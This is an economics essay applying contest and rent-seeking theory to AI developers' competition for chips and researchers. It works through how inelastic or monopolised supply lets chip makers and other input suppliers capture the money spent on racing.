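# Inelastic input supply in the AI race: who captures the money spent on racing

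## Races as contests, and the assumption that inputs are plentiful

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete for a lead largely by buying chips built for AI computation, claims on the factories that make those chips, and the working time of a small number of researchers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $7.33 billion in 2025 on infrastructure and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models), more than half of its operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the first half of 2026 alone, it spent $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least two thirds of that went to training, research and internal use, and the rest to serving customers.

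Suppose two such developers each spend another billion dollars to get ahead. Who receives the money depends on whether sellers can supply more chips at the same price. If they can, the two billion pays for more chips, including the silicon, electricity and labour needed to make them. If they can't, the developers bid up the price of the existing chips, and most of the money goes to whoever owned what was scarce. The race then costs more without going much faster. Economists have studied races of this kind since the 1960s, and they have mostly assumed, often without saying so, that inputs are plentiful.

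### The vocabulary of contests

A contest is a competition in which each side spends to raise its chance of winning a prize, and the losers do not get their spending back. Two firms lobbying for one television licence are in a contest, but two bidders at an ordinary auction are not, because the losing bidder pays nothing. The prize, written V, is what winning is worth to a contestant. If a licence will earn $40 million in profit, V is $40 million.

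Spending is the money that a contestant pays for inputs, and effort is the quantity of inputs that it gets. If a developer pays $3 billion for 100,000 chips, its spending is $3 billion and its effort is 100,000 chips. If the price of a chip doubles, the same spending buys half the effort. Most of the theory doesn't distinguish between the two, but nearly everything about who captures the money depends on the difference.

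A contest success function is the formula that turns the contestants' efforts into their chances of winning. In the simplest version each side's chance is its share of the total, so a developer with three quarters of the chips wins three times out of four. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, set out the general form that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980:

p₁ = e₁^β / (e₁^β + e₂^β + … + eₙ^β)

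Here e is what each contestant puts in, and β measures how decisive a lead is. When β equals 1, each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total input. In the limit as β grows, the contestant who puts in the most is certain to win, however small its lead. This limit is an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins and every bidder pays.

Rent is the amount an input's owner is paid above the minimum needed to bring the input into use. A researcher who would have taken a job for $1 million and is paid $5 million receives $4 million of rent. This is close to the textbook meaning in Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, which is what producers get minus the minimum for which they would have produced. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied when the price rises by one per cent. If a 10 per cent price rise increases the quantity of chips supplied by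 20 per cent, ε is 2. If it increases the quantity by 1 per cent, ε is 0.1 and supply is inelastic. Supply is perfectly elastic when buyers can get as much as they want at the going price, as is roughly true for an AI company buying office chairs.

### How contestants use up a prize

The theory began with a puzzle about monopoly. Economists in the 1950s measured the harm a monopolist does by the sales lost to its higher prices. They left out the extra money that the remaining customers pay, because it only moves from customers to the owner. The harm came out implausibly small, at 0.07 per cent of national product in one well-known American estimate. In 1962 Robert Mundell warned that unless someone re-examined economists' tools, someone else would conclude that economics no longer mattered. Tullock quoted this warning at the start of his 1967 article, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies,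 and Theft*.

Tullock's answer was that people spend money to become monopolists. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) gives the example of a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 if its competitors left the industry, and can force them out by investing $99. It makes the investment, and its books show a profit of $1. Anyone who judges the monopoly by those books will think it harmless. Theft also uses up resources in this way. The stolen money only changes hands, but thieves spend time stealing and victims buy locks because there is something to steal. Anne Krueger independently developed much the same theory in a 1974 study of import licences in India and Turkey, and named the activity rent seeking.

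Rent dissipation occurs when competitors use up a prize's value by spending to win it. In this older phrase, "rent" means the prize itself, such as a monopoly profit or a privilege, not what suppliers receive.

How much the contestants spend depends on the rules. In the simplest contest, with n equal contestants, Hillman and Long show that total spending comes to (n − 1)/n of the prize, so two contestants spend half of it and ten spend nine tenths. If two AI developers compete for a prize of $40 billion, each spends $10 billion and has an even chance of winning. Spending another billion would raise a developer's chance from 50 to about 52.4 per cent, which is worth only about $0.95 billion, so neither spends more. Unequal contestants spend less. If winning is worth $40 billion to one developer and only $10 billion to the other, the total falls from $20 billion to $8 billion.

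An all-pay auction is harsher. A rival can always beat a fixed bid by a dollar, so each contestant has to keep its bid unpredictable. Two equal contestants each pick a bid at random between zero and V, and spend half of V on average. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, proved that total outlays equal the prize on average with two or more contestants, though the total in any single contest may be well above or below that. When the contestants dislike risk, the average is less than the prize.

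All these results concern monetary outlays. Hillman and Samet explain in a note that their question is about the value, at market prices, of the resources contestants use. Drawing conclusions about real resources takes a further step, which the usual notation hides. A contestant's expected gain is its chance of winning times V, minus e. The same e enters the contest success function, so spending and effort are treated as one number. The exponent β allows a contestant's own outlay to become less effective as it grows, but one side's purchases never raise input prices for the other. Current work keeps this convention. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) measures effort in units of its own cost, so an effort of x costs x. The convention is harmless if inputs are plentiful, but if they are not, contestants can spend the prize's full value while very few real resources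 go into the contest.

### Posner's two assumptions

In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, Richard Posner (1974), then a law professor at Chicago, wanted to measure what monopoly costs society, including the money spent on trying to become a monopolist. The working paper became an article in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1975. This spending is hard to observe because most of it goes on lobbying campaigns that fail, so Posner inferred it from the size of the prize, which required two assumptions.

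One assumption is that anyone can compete to become a monopolist, so firms keep spending until their expected profit is zero. If ten firms have equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million, each will spend $100,000. Nine of them lose what they spent and the winner looks enormously profitable, but together the firms spend $1 million, the full value of the prize.

The other assumption, which links the spending to real resources, is that the costs of becoming a monopolist are constant. This means, in effect, that lawyers, consultants and office space are in perfectly elastic supply, so the firms can hire more of them without driving up the price. Each dollar of spending then draws a dollar's worth of resources away from other uses, so spending $1 million wastes $1 million of resources.

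Together, these two assumptions greatly raise the estimated cost of monopoly. Posner took an existing estimate, which put the harm from monopoly in American manufacturing at 0.1 per cent of national product, and calculated that including the contest would raise it to about 3.4 per cent. He did not believe the figure, because the underlying data came from reported rates of profit, which the costs of the contest should already have reduced. Still, it illustrates how much the assumptions matter, since all but 0.1 of the 3.4 percentage points come from treating the monopolist's profit as a measure of resources used up.

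Posner defended the assumption of constant costs in a single sentence, saying he saw little reason to believe that obtaining monopolies takes resources whose long-run supply is inelastic. This is a sensible guess for the cases he considered, which included airline regulation and broadcasting licences. A firm that wants a licence hires lawyers, and the country has many lawyers, nearly all of whom do other work.

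Posner considered the alternative in footnote 30. If marginal costs rise, he wrote, the cost to society is less than the private spending, and the difference is rent to the suppliers of resources specialised to the activity of obtaining monopolies. He gave no example of this, but his case of the ten firms can be adapted. Suppose the firms can get the licence only through ten well-connected lobbyists, each of whom would do the work for $20,000 and has no better use for his connections. The firms bid until each lobbyist costs $100,000. Total spending is still $1 million, but society gives up only $200,000 worth of the lobbyists' time, and the lobbyists receive the other $800,000 as rent. If the value of the licence doubled, their fees would double, but they would do no more lobbying.

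George Stigler had already objected in 1956 that some monopoly profits may go to the suppliers of a firm's inputs as rents and so never appear as profit, a point that Posner mentions in passing. Later in the paper, Posner drops the assumption of constant costs and draws the market for monopolies with an upward-sloping supply curve. He then lists a less elastic supply of inputs as one of three ways to reduce the social cost of the contest. Tullock made a similar point in 1980. According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), he included steeper marginal costs among the devices that could make rent seeking less wasteful.

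Posner's illustration of inelastic inputs is an odd one. Trade unions, he observed, often reserved membership for people who were white, or were the sons of members, and since nobody can buy such a status, nobody spends anything trying to. Chips and researchers differ from this in one important way. They are scarce, but they are for sale, so the spending goes ahead and the price absorbs it. (Money that reaches a supplier may also set off a fresh contest to become the supplier, as Posner said of bribes.)

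The best-known attack on Posner, Franklin Fisher's 1985 article in the same journal, subtitled "Posner Reconsidered", targeted his other assumption. According to Hillman and Samet, Fisher argued partly that the conditions for competitive rent seeking were absent. Connections, inside knowledge or incumbency can limit a contest to a few participants, who need not spend the whole prize. Fisher also pointed out that the existence of a rent does not prove a social cost, because some rents were never open to contest and others are earned by being better at the job. Rogerson (1982), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, had already shown that firms spend less than the whole prize when some of them have an advantage, such as an incumbent's at a periodic licence hearing.

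Hillman and Samet offered the all-pay auction as an answer to Fisher's point about small numbers, and it works well for contests that the highest spender always wins. Fisher's objection still has some force for AI, where the leading developers are few and unequal, and total spending may well stay below the value of the prize. Fisher's two points don't address who receives the money, which is the subject of footnote 30.

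### Why AI may be the exception

Recent models of the AI race do not help much here because they address different questions. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance a dangerous technology at a fixed speed until they decide to stop. In its leading example, a contest success function divides the profits between them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has competing labs choose what share of their compute to put into research, while the compute itself doubles every six months whatever they do. These simplifications are reasonable for studying the risk of catastrophe, which is the subject of both papers, but neither model has a market in which one developer's order raises the price another pays.

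The inputs to the AI race look much more like the ten lobbyists than like lawyers in general. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Google is also a direct competitor. Few plants can make the most advanced chips, and a new one takes years to build. People can learn to lead a very large training run only by taking part in one, and not many companies have ever paid for one. These inputs are also specialised in the sense of footnote 30. An AI researcher's next-best job may be a good one, but it is unlikely to pay close to what a developer in a race will offer.

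Posner had the long run in mind, when people can build factories and train researchers, but a race may not last that long. Anthropic links its recent revenue to computing capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. In Gan's calibration, which is illustrative and not a forecast, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the decisive stretch of a race is about as long as the wait for an order of chips, the short-run elasticity of supply is the relevant one, and it is nearly always lower than the long-run elasticity.

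None of this proves that suppliers are collecting most of the money. Anthropic told investors that it has consistently worked in a "compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it had compute to serve, which suggests inelastic supply. But its spending on compute and infrastructure rose almost fourfold, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, and we can't tell from the totals how much of that increase came from higher prices and how much from buying more compute.

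## How a fixed supply turns spending into higher prices

A model with two labs and one input is enough to work out how extra spending divides between higher prices and more of the input. The input here is AI chips, or accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, but the algebra would be the same for researchers' time.

### Two labs buying chips

Lab 1 buys x₁ chips and lab 2 buys x₂, both at price p. Winning is worth V, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of the chips. Lab 1's expected gain is

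V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − p·x₁

Lab 1 takes the price and lab 2's purchases as given. One more chip raises its chance of winning by x₂/(x₁ + x₂)², so it keeps buying until

V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = p

Lab 2's condition is the same but with x₁ in the numerator, so both conditions can hold only if the labs buy equal amounts. Each lab then buys V/(4p) chips and spends V/4. Together they spend V/2, regardless of the price.

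Suppose V is $200 billion and the two labs buy 2 million chips in total. They spend $100 billion, so each chip costs $50,000. That price equals the value of an extra chip to either lab. When each has 1 million chips, one more raises a lab's chance of winning by one in 4 million, and a four-millionth of $200 billion is $50,000. At a price of $100,000, each lab would buy only half a million chips. An extra chip would then raise its chance of winning by one in 2 million, which is worth $100,000. Doubling the price therefore halves the quantity and leaves total spending at $100 billion.

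This happens because each lab's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two holdings. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, discusses the property that chances of winning don't depend on the units used to measure effort, such as hours or minutes. Doubling the chip price works like a change of units. If both labs buy half as many chips at twice the price, their spending and their chances stay the same, and neither has a reason to act differently. In Corchón's formula for any number of equal contestants with a constant cost per unit of effort, that cost also cancels out of total spending.

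In a laboratory experiment, Millner and Pratt had pairs of people compete for an $8 prize. Spending came fairly close to the prediction: each person was predicted to spend $2, and on average they spent $2.24. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) discuss the experiment in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*.

### Adding the sellers

Nothing so far determines the price. For that we need to know how many chips sellers will offer, and a simple assumption is

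X = k·p^ε

where X is the total number of chips, ε is the elasticity of supply and k sets the scale. Corchón's formula has no sellers in it. The next steps join it to this textbook supply curve, and they are algebra worked out here, not a published result.

The labs spend V/2, so p·X = V/2. Substituting the supply curve for X gives

p = (V/2k)^(1/(1+ε))

The price of chips therefore grows as V^(1/(1+ε)), and the quantity grows as V^(ε/(1+ε)). The exponents add up to one because spending, which is price times quantity, grows in proportion to V.

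The supply curve also shows how much of the money is rent, because its height at each chip is the lowest price at which that chip would have come to market. The area under the curve is the real cost to society, as in Posner's diagram of the market for monopolies, and the area between the curve and the price is rent. For this curve, rent is p·X/(1+ε), so suppliers keep 1/(1+ε) of all spending as rent and the rest covers the cost of supplying the chips. Posner mentioned this rent in footnote 30 but did not quantify it.

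The share of the money that sellers keep depends on how much less they would supply at lower prices. If ε is 1, they would still offer half of the 2 million chips at $25,000, and they keep half of the money. If ε is 4, they would offer only 125,000 chips at that price. Most of the chips therefore cost nearly as much to supply as they sell for, and sellers keep only a fifth of the money.

Now let V double to $400 billion, so that the labs' spending doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion. Each row below starts from 2 million chips at $50,000 apiece.

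| Elasticity of supply (ε) | New price | Chips bought | Suppliers' share of spending | Rent to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 (×2) | 2.00 million (×1) | 100% | $200 billion |
| 1 | $70,700 (×1.41) | 2.83 million (×1.41) | 50% | $100 billion |
| 4 | $57,400 (×1.15) | 3.48 million (×1.74) | 20% | $40 billion |

When ε is 0, the labs pay an extra $100 billion for chips they would have had anyway, and each still has an even chance of winning. When ε is 4, most of the extra money pays for making more chips.

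The price rises proportionally more than the number of chips only if ε is below 1. This condition is stricter than everyday scarcity. An input can be expensive, hard to get and very profitable to sell, and still have an elasticity of 2. In that case, suppliers keep a third of the money, and the racers get much more of the input as spending rises.

The 100 per cent in the first row assumes that the chips cost nothing to supply, which is fair for chips that already exist but not for chips that someone still has to make. Suppose instead that each chip costs $10,000 to make, and that the factories can't make more than 2 million. Before V doubles, $20 billion of the labs' spending covers production and $80 billion is rent. Afterwards, production still costs $20 billion and the rent is $180 billion. The suppliers now keep 90 per cent of the total as rent instead of 100 per cent, but they still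 keep all of the $100 billion increase.

### More labs, and more decisive contests

With n equal labs, and with the exponent β measuring how decisive a lead is, Corchón finds that total spending is

β·V·(n − 1)/n

Total spending doesn't depend on the chip price here either, so anything that raises spending affects the chip market in the same way as a larger prize. Going from two labs to four raises total spending from half of the prize to three quarters. If supply stays at 2 million chips, the price rises from $50,000 to $75,000 per chip, and each lab gets half as many chips as before. Raising β from 1 to 2 in a two-lab race doubles spending, and the table applies unchanged.

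The formula holds only while there is a pure equilibrium, in which each lab buys one definite amount. A lab's expected gain is V·(n − β(n − 1))/n². This is negative once β exceeds n/(n − 1), and a lab would then do better to buy nothing. This limit on β is 2 for two labs and about 1.11 for ten. At the limit, the labs' expected gains are zero, and *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that they stay at zero for every higher β.

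Baye and colleagues showed that beyond the limit, two contestants have to randomise, as in an all-pay auction, and on average they spend the whole prize between them and no more. Economists had sometimes applied the simple formula there anyway. At β = 3 it implies spending of 150 per cent of the prize, but people in Millner and Pratt's experiment with that exponent spent 84 per cent. Suppliers therefore can't expect to collect more than the value of the prize from the race, however decisive a small lead becomes.

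Labs that differ in efficiency spend less in total than equally efficient ones, as do labs that value the prize differently. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, analyse a contest between two rivals, one of whom gets more out of each dollar. Under their formula, if one lab gets twice as much research out of every chip, total spending is 44 per cent of the prize instead of 50. The two labs still buy the same number of chips, but the more efficient one has a two-in-three chance of winning. With supply fixed at 2 million chips, the price would be about $44,400, so chip makers earn more from a close race than from a lopsided one.

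### Inputs that other people want too

Labs in a race are not the only buyers of accelerators. Banks, universities and drug companies use them as well, and what the race can get is the total supply minus what everyone else buys at the going price. When the price rises, sellers may make more chips and other buyers will make do with fewer, and both of these leave more for the labs. Supply to the race is therefore more elastic than total supply. If the labs buy a fraction s of all chips, and other buyers cut their purchases by η per cent when the price rises by one per cent, then

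elasticity of supply to the race = ε/s + η·(1 − s)/s

This is the same subtraction that trade economists use to work out how much a country will export.

The formula also quantifies Posner's assumption that lawyers are plentiful. Suppose no new lawyers can qualify (ε = 0) and η = 1. If contests for monopolies employ one lawyer in a hundred, the supply of lawyers to those contests still has an elasticity of 99.

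The outcome is different when the race already buys much of the supply. Suppose the world makes exactly 4 million accelerators, and at $50,000 each the labs buy 2 million and everyone else buys the other 2 million. The other buyers have a fixed budget of $100 billion, so η is 1. The elasticity of supply to the race is then also 1, even though no more chips can be made. If V doubles, the labs spend $200 billion. Total spending rises to $300 billion for the same 4 million chips, so the price rises to $75,000. The labs get 2.67 million chips, a third more than before, and the other buyers lose a third of theirs.

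If V doubles again, the price rises by two thirds, to $125,000, but the labs get only a fifth more chips. By then they are buying 80 per cent of the supply, so few chips remain to take from other buyers, and the labs are mostly bidding against each other.

To work out how much of the money sellers keep with the 1/(1+ε) split, we need to use the elasticity of total supply, which can be much lower than the elasticity of supply to the race. After the first doubling, the labs had a third more chips, which looks like a moderately elastic supply. But the factories made no more chips than before, so all of the extra $100 billion was rent to the sellers. The elasticity of supply to the race is still the right one for predicting how much effort will grow.

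### Why supply becomes more elastic with time

Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) gives the classic account of how supply elasticity changes with time. He imagined a cattle disease that makes meat scarce for a year or two, so people want more fish. Owners can send old boats back to sea, and good wages can persuade sailors to fish instead of joining a ship, but there isn't time to train more fishermen, so the price of fish rises. If people permanently lose their taste for meat, others will build boats and learn the trade. Unless the sea runs short of fish, the price may then end up lower than it started, because boat-building and net-making will have become larger and better organised.

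The table can be read in the same way, with time running down the page. In the first months after V doubles, the labs can only bid for chips that exist or are already on order, and the price rises to $100,000. As factories add shifts and then new production lines, the price might fall to about $70,700, and after some years to $57,400. The suppliers' share of the money falls from all of it to a fifth. The elasticities are illustrative, and the length of each stage would have to be measured.

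Inputs also differ in how fast their supply can grow. Marshall noted that the printing trade can't add skilled typesetters nearly as fast as it can add type and presses. He thought the number of fishermen could grow to almost any extent within a generation, because the work needs training but no exceptional natural qualities. If leading AI research needs exceptional natural qualities, the supply of top researchers may stay inelastic long after the supply of chips has caught up with demand.

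A high long-run elasticity does little to bring prices down if demand never stops growing. Marshall quotes the economist Thomas Tooke on saltpetre, hemp and iron, whose prices rose steeply when armies and navies bought more of them in wartime, and tended to fall back whenever that demand was not growing rapidly. Marshall concluded that a continuous increase in demand can keep a price up for several years. The same thing can happen in the two-lab race. After V doubles, the price can return to $50,000 only once sellers are willing to supply 4 million chips at that price. If V doubles again before then, the price will still be high when the new factories open, even though they were a sensible response to the first increase.

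Marshall also qualified the idea that short-run income is all rent. An existing factory's earnings resemble rent because they don't affect how much capacity exists today. But if those earnings don't cover the cost of the business in the long run, production will gradually fall. Part of what chip makers collect in a shortage may therefore be the return that persuaded them to build their factories.

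### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that spending is always the same fraction of the prize, so doubling V doubles spending. In other models, the fraction depends on the size of the prize. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a large contest in which luck enters as random noise and a contestant's costs rise with the square of its effort. Doubling the award quadruples total costs, so contestants spend less than the awards are worth when the awards are small and more when they are large. Dickson et al. get the opposite pattern by assuming that each extra dollar of prize matters less to contestants than the last, which leads them to spend a larger share of a small prize than of a large one. This assumption suits a person better than a company whose shareholders would like $400 billion about twice as much as $200 billion, but it may apply if founders care more about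 winning at all than about how much they win.

In either case the suppliers' share of the labs' spending is 1/(1+ε), because that share depends only on the supply curve. The cases differ in how fast spending grows with the prize. If doubling the prize raises spending by only half, the price rises by 50 per cent when supply is fixed and by 22 per cent when ε is 1.

Another assumption is that chips are worth nothing outside the race. In reality a lab can use them to serve paying customers whether or not it wins. Corchón allows the prize to grow with the contestants' total effort. In the simplest case this works out, after a line of algebra, as if every chip earned its owner a fixed amount a in addition to a chance at the prize. The two-lab price becomes

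p = a + V/(2X)

If each of the 2 million chips earns $20,000 from customers, the price is $70,000 instead of $50,000. When V doubles and supply stays fixed, the price rises by only 71 per cent, to $120,000, so the price of an input with good commercial uses understates how sharply the race has intensified. The extra $100 billion still goes to the sellers. A high chip price is not by itself evidence of a race, because higher earnings from customers would also raise the price.

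Price-taking is the assumption most open to doubt. A lab that buys half of the world's accelerators must know that its orders push the price up. Menezes and Quiggin (2009), in *Markets for Influence*, tested what difference this makes. They treated a contest as a market in which rivals buy influence, such as votes, from sellers whose price rises in step with the total amount sold, which corresponds to ε = 1. The outcome depends on what the rivals choose:

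| What each rival chooses | Share of the prize spent, n rivals | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity to buy | (n − 1)/(n + 1) | one third |
| A budget to spend | (n − 1)/n | one half |
| A price to offer | all of it | all of it |

The middle row matches the result for price-taking labs and holds for any supply curve. If both labs pay the same price, each lab's share of the chips equals its share of the total spending, whatever the price is. Labs that fix budgets will therefore spend a total of V/2 even if they know they are driving up the price.

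Labs that choose how many chips to order hold back, because each knows that a larger order will raise the price of every chip it buys. Extending Menezes and Quiggin's case to other supply elasticities, ε, shows that two such labs together spend ε/(2ε + 1) of the prize. With a prize of $200 billion, this is $89 billion if ε is 4, but only $17 billion if ε is 0.1. This seriously challenges the model, because the labs hold back most when supply is least elastic, which is when suppliers collect the most in the model.

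This restraint, however, depends on each lab believing that its rival will buy the same number of chips whatever they cost. That is nearly impossible when the total supply is almost fixed, because every chip one lab buys leaves one fewer for the other. (A lab that values depriving its rival of chips for its own sake will bid more.) Large technology companies also tend to announce their investment plans in dollars, which is closer to choosing a budget than a quantity. Labs competing to hire the same researcher are choosing prices, so the bidding could use up more of the prize. Half of the prize therefore seems a reasonable central estimate for chips, and possibly a low one for people, provided that the labs don't coordinate their buying and no seller has the power to set the price.

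For a given supply elasticity ε, total spending is a constant fraction of V under each of the three ways of competing. So if ε is 1 and V doubles, the price rises by 41 per cent in every case, from $40,800 when the labs choose quantities, $50,000 when they choose budgets and $70,700 when they choose prices.

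## When the supplier sets the price

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's accelerators, sets its own prices, and its customers choose whether to buy. The analysis so far has instead treated chip sellers like wheat farmers, who take the market price as given and offer more when it is higher. A seller that sets its own price can earn more than it would from a shortage alone, and may have reason to prolong the shortage.

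### Scarcity rent and monopoly margin

Scarcity rent arises because nobody can expand the supply of an input, and sellers can earn it even when they compete. If a hundred growers own all the land suited to a famous wine, none of them controls the price, but all of them can earn far more than their costs. A monopoly margin is the profit a seller earns because buyers have few alternatives, even if the seller could easily produce more. For example, a company with a drug patent can charge $1,000 for a pill that costs $1 to make while its factory runs at half capacity.

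Both the growers and the drug company charge more than it would cost them to produce another unit, so a gap between price and cost shows only that somebody is earning a rent. Checking whether the factories are full helps identify which kind. If they have spare capacity and the price is still far above cost, the seller is holding back output, and the gap is a monopoly margin. If they are full, at least part of the gap is usually scarcity rent. If the seller also rations orders, some customers are paying less for chips than others would, so the seller isn't collecting all of the scarcity rent. A slower test is to see whether the gap shrinks when new capacity opens, because scarcity rent falls as supply catches up with demand, while a monopoly margin can persist.

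Nvidia gives a mixed result. In November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that demand still exceeds supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That points to scarcity. But the scarce factories mostly belong to other companies. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, an estimate from a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia keeps about 80 per cent of the B200's price after production costs. In Epoch's sales data the chip sells for about $37,000, which leaves some $30,000. If memory or factory space were the only thing in short supply, its owners could have raised their prices until most of that money was theirs. Nvidia has kept it, which suggests that buyers also lacked a good substitute for its designs. (Part of the $30,000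 pays for research and software, which production costs leave out.)

### A monopolist that sells only to racers

In the two-lab race for a prize of $200 billion, the labs together spend $100 billion on chips regardless of the price per chip. Suppose one company makes all the chips at a cost of $10,000 each and can make as many as it wants.

| Chips sold | Price per chip | Cost of production | Seller's profit |
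|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $50,000 | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| 200,000 | $500,000 | $2 billion | $98 billion |
| 2,000 | $50 million | $0.02 billion | $99.98 billion |

Revenue is the same in every row, so the seller can raise its profit only by making fewer chips. It has no best quantity, because a smaller quantity is always more profitable as long as it is above zero.

One reason nobody sells chips this way is that chips are useful outside the race. If each of X chips earns a from customers, the price is again a + V/(2X). With a production cost of c per chip, the monopolist's profit comes to

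V/2 + (a − c)·X

If a is $20,000 and c is $10,000, each additional chip now adds $10,000 to profit, so the monopolist wants to sell more. But customers will pay less to use each chip as the number of chips grows, so the seller stops adding chips at the same point as an ordinary monopolist.

The prize has no effect on where it stops. The seller receives V/2 from the race however many chips it makes, so doubling the prize brings it another $100 billion and no reason to make even one more chip. A monopolist can therefore make supply to the race perfectly inelastic even though its factories could expand. (This too is an extension of the contest model, not a published result.)

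Outside customers give more protection when there are more of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that most AI computing power is used outside the leading labs, but that OpenAI and Anthropic may quickly increase their share. The protection fails if the seller can charge racers more than it charges other customers, such as banks. That is hard to do when labs can rent chips from cloud companies that bought them at the ordinary price.

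Adding a second chip maker has a surprisingly large effect. In the earlier case where chips are worth nothing outside the race, the labs spend a fixed $100 billion, and two chip makers choosing how much to produce compete for shares of it. Menezes and Quiggin point out that this game is mathematically the same as a contest, a result they credit to Okuguchi and Szidarovszky. The labs' $100 billion is the prize, and production is the effort. Each chip maker therefore spends a quarter of the prize, $25 billion, to make 2.5 million chips. Together they sell 5 million chips at $20,000 each, twice what a chip costs to make. With three equal sellers, the price would be $15,000.

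If V doubles, the two sellers make twice as many chips and the price stays at $20,000. They keep half of the extra money as margin and the other half goes toward making more chips, whereas none of it did with a single seller.

This works only if the sellers can expand. Suppose both depend on the same plant, which can finish only 2 million chips. They will run it at full capacity, and the price will return to $50,000. Of the $40,000 above cost, $10,000 is monopoly margin, which would remain even if the plant could grow without limit. The other $30,000 is scarcity rent, which competition between the two chip makers does not reduce.

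### Threats and long relationships

A seller may keep its price down to discourage customers from designing their own chips. If designing a chip costs $1 billion and making each one costs $10,000, a buyer that designs its own would spend $20,000 per chip if it needs 100,000 of them, and $11,000 if it needs a million. Only the largest buyers can threaten to design their own, but they make up much of the market. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

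A company can get a better deal from Nvidia by credibly threatening to switch to other chips, even if it never does. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, argues that Google's TPUs perform so well for their cost that companies gain from adopting them even before turning one on.

Nvidia also has to sell to the same customers next year. It has absorbed higher component costs to honour existing orders at the agreed prices, but Tom's Hardware reports that it will introduce new pricing in its next fiscal year to offset those costs.

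### Selling to both sides

Economists who study the arms trade have analysed nearly the same problem. In *War profiteering*, Vesperoni (2014) models a dealer who makes each of two rivals a take-it-or-leave-it offer of weapons. He proves that the dealer earns most by arming both if weapons are cheap enough to make and the rivals' shares always add up to the whole prize.

Suppose two rivals start with equal claims on a $200 billion prize, and a shipment of weapons would give one side 80 per cent of it against an unarmed opponent. A sole buyer's share would rise from $100 billion to $160 billion, so it would pay up to $60 billion. If its opponent is also buying, its share would be $40 billion without the weapons and $100 billion with them, so it would again pay up to $60 billion. The dealer can therefore collect $120 billion from the two, leaving each with $40 billion. Vesperoni describes buyers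 as willing to pay more when the opponent is armed, but for equal shipments his formulas give the same amount either way. However, a buyer facing an armed opponent pays to avoid a loss, and can't end up with more than it started with.

This dealer takes 60 per cent of the prize, compared with the 50 per cent that the labs spend at an ordinary market price. If the weapons were more decisive, he could take nearly all of it. The estimate of half the prize is therefore too low for a supplier that can make each lab a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

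The theorem can fail when a third party also has a claim on the prize. If that party is already armed, the dealer may prefer to sell to only one side. In one of Vesperoni's cases, the dealer sells to one side if weapons bring increasing returns and to both if they bring diminishing returns. The AI race may be closer to this case, because Google uses its own chips to compete with Nvidia's customers.

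Vesperoni also gives historical examples of suppliers arming both sides. Gunsmiths in Liège armed both the Dutch rebels and their Spanish enemies, and in the 1880s the Swedish firm Nordenfelt sold early submarines to both Greece and the Ottoman Empire. These examples don't show how much of the prize the suppliers kept.

A supplier can even collect money without selling anything. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies the sale of a single object whose sale to one buyer harms the others. Suppose the object is worth $10 billion to either of two rivals and would cost the other $30 billion. The seller can tell each rival that the other will get the object if that rival refuses to pay. A buyer would then pay up to $40 billion, the value of the object plus the harm avoided. But the seller can earn more by keeping the object and charging each rival $30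 billion, for a total of $60 billion. The paper's motivating example is Ukraine, which received large payments from the United States and Russia as it gave up its nuclear arsenal.

The strategy works only if buyers believe the seller's threats and the object can't be split. A chip maker with millions of units to sell and shareholders expecting revenue would struggle to convince buyers that it might sell none. The result is more relevant to a single scarce asset, such as the next available large data centre.

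Some suppliers also compete in the race. Malizard and Pietri, in *Trading Arms*, consider countries that sell weapons to their own enemies, and argue that both sides may benefit. Google's position is similar when it supplies Anthropic. Under a deal reported in City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*, Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. The deal strengthens a rival, but if Anthropic would otherwise buy similar chips from Nvidia, Google would lose the revenue by refusing and slow Anthropic down very little.

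### Several bottlenecks in a row

Nvidia or another company designs an accelerator, a foundry such as TSMC in Taiwan prints its circuits using lithography machines, and other suppliers make its high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Advanced packaging then joins the parts. Every accelerator needs all of these stages, so the stage with the least capacity limits how many can be made.

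Suppose firms compete at every stage, the labs spend $100 billion a year on chips, and each chip costs $10,000 to make. Packagers can finish 2 million chips a year, memory makers can supply enough for 2.5 million, and foundries enough for 3 million. Memory makers and foundries have spare capacity, so competition within each group pushes their prices down to cost. The labs' $100 billion buys 2 million finished chips at $50,000 each. Packagers have more customers than they can serve, so they collect the whole $40,000 above cost on each chip, or $80 billion in total.

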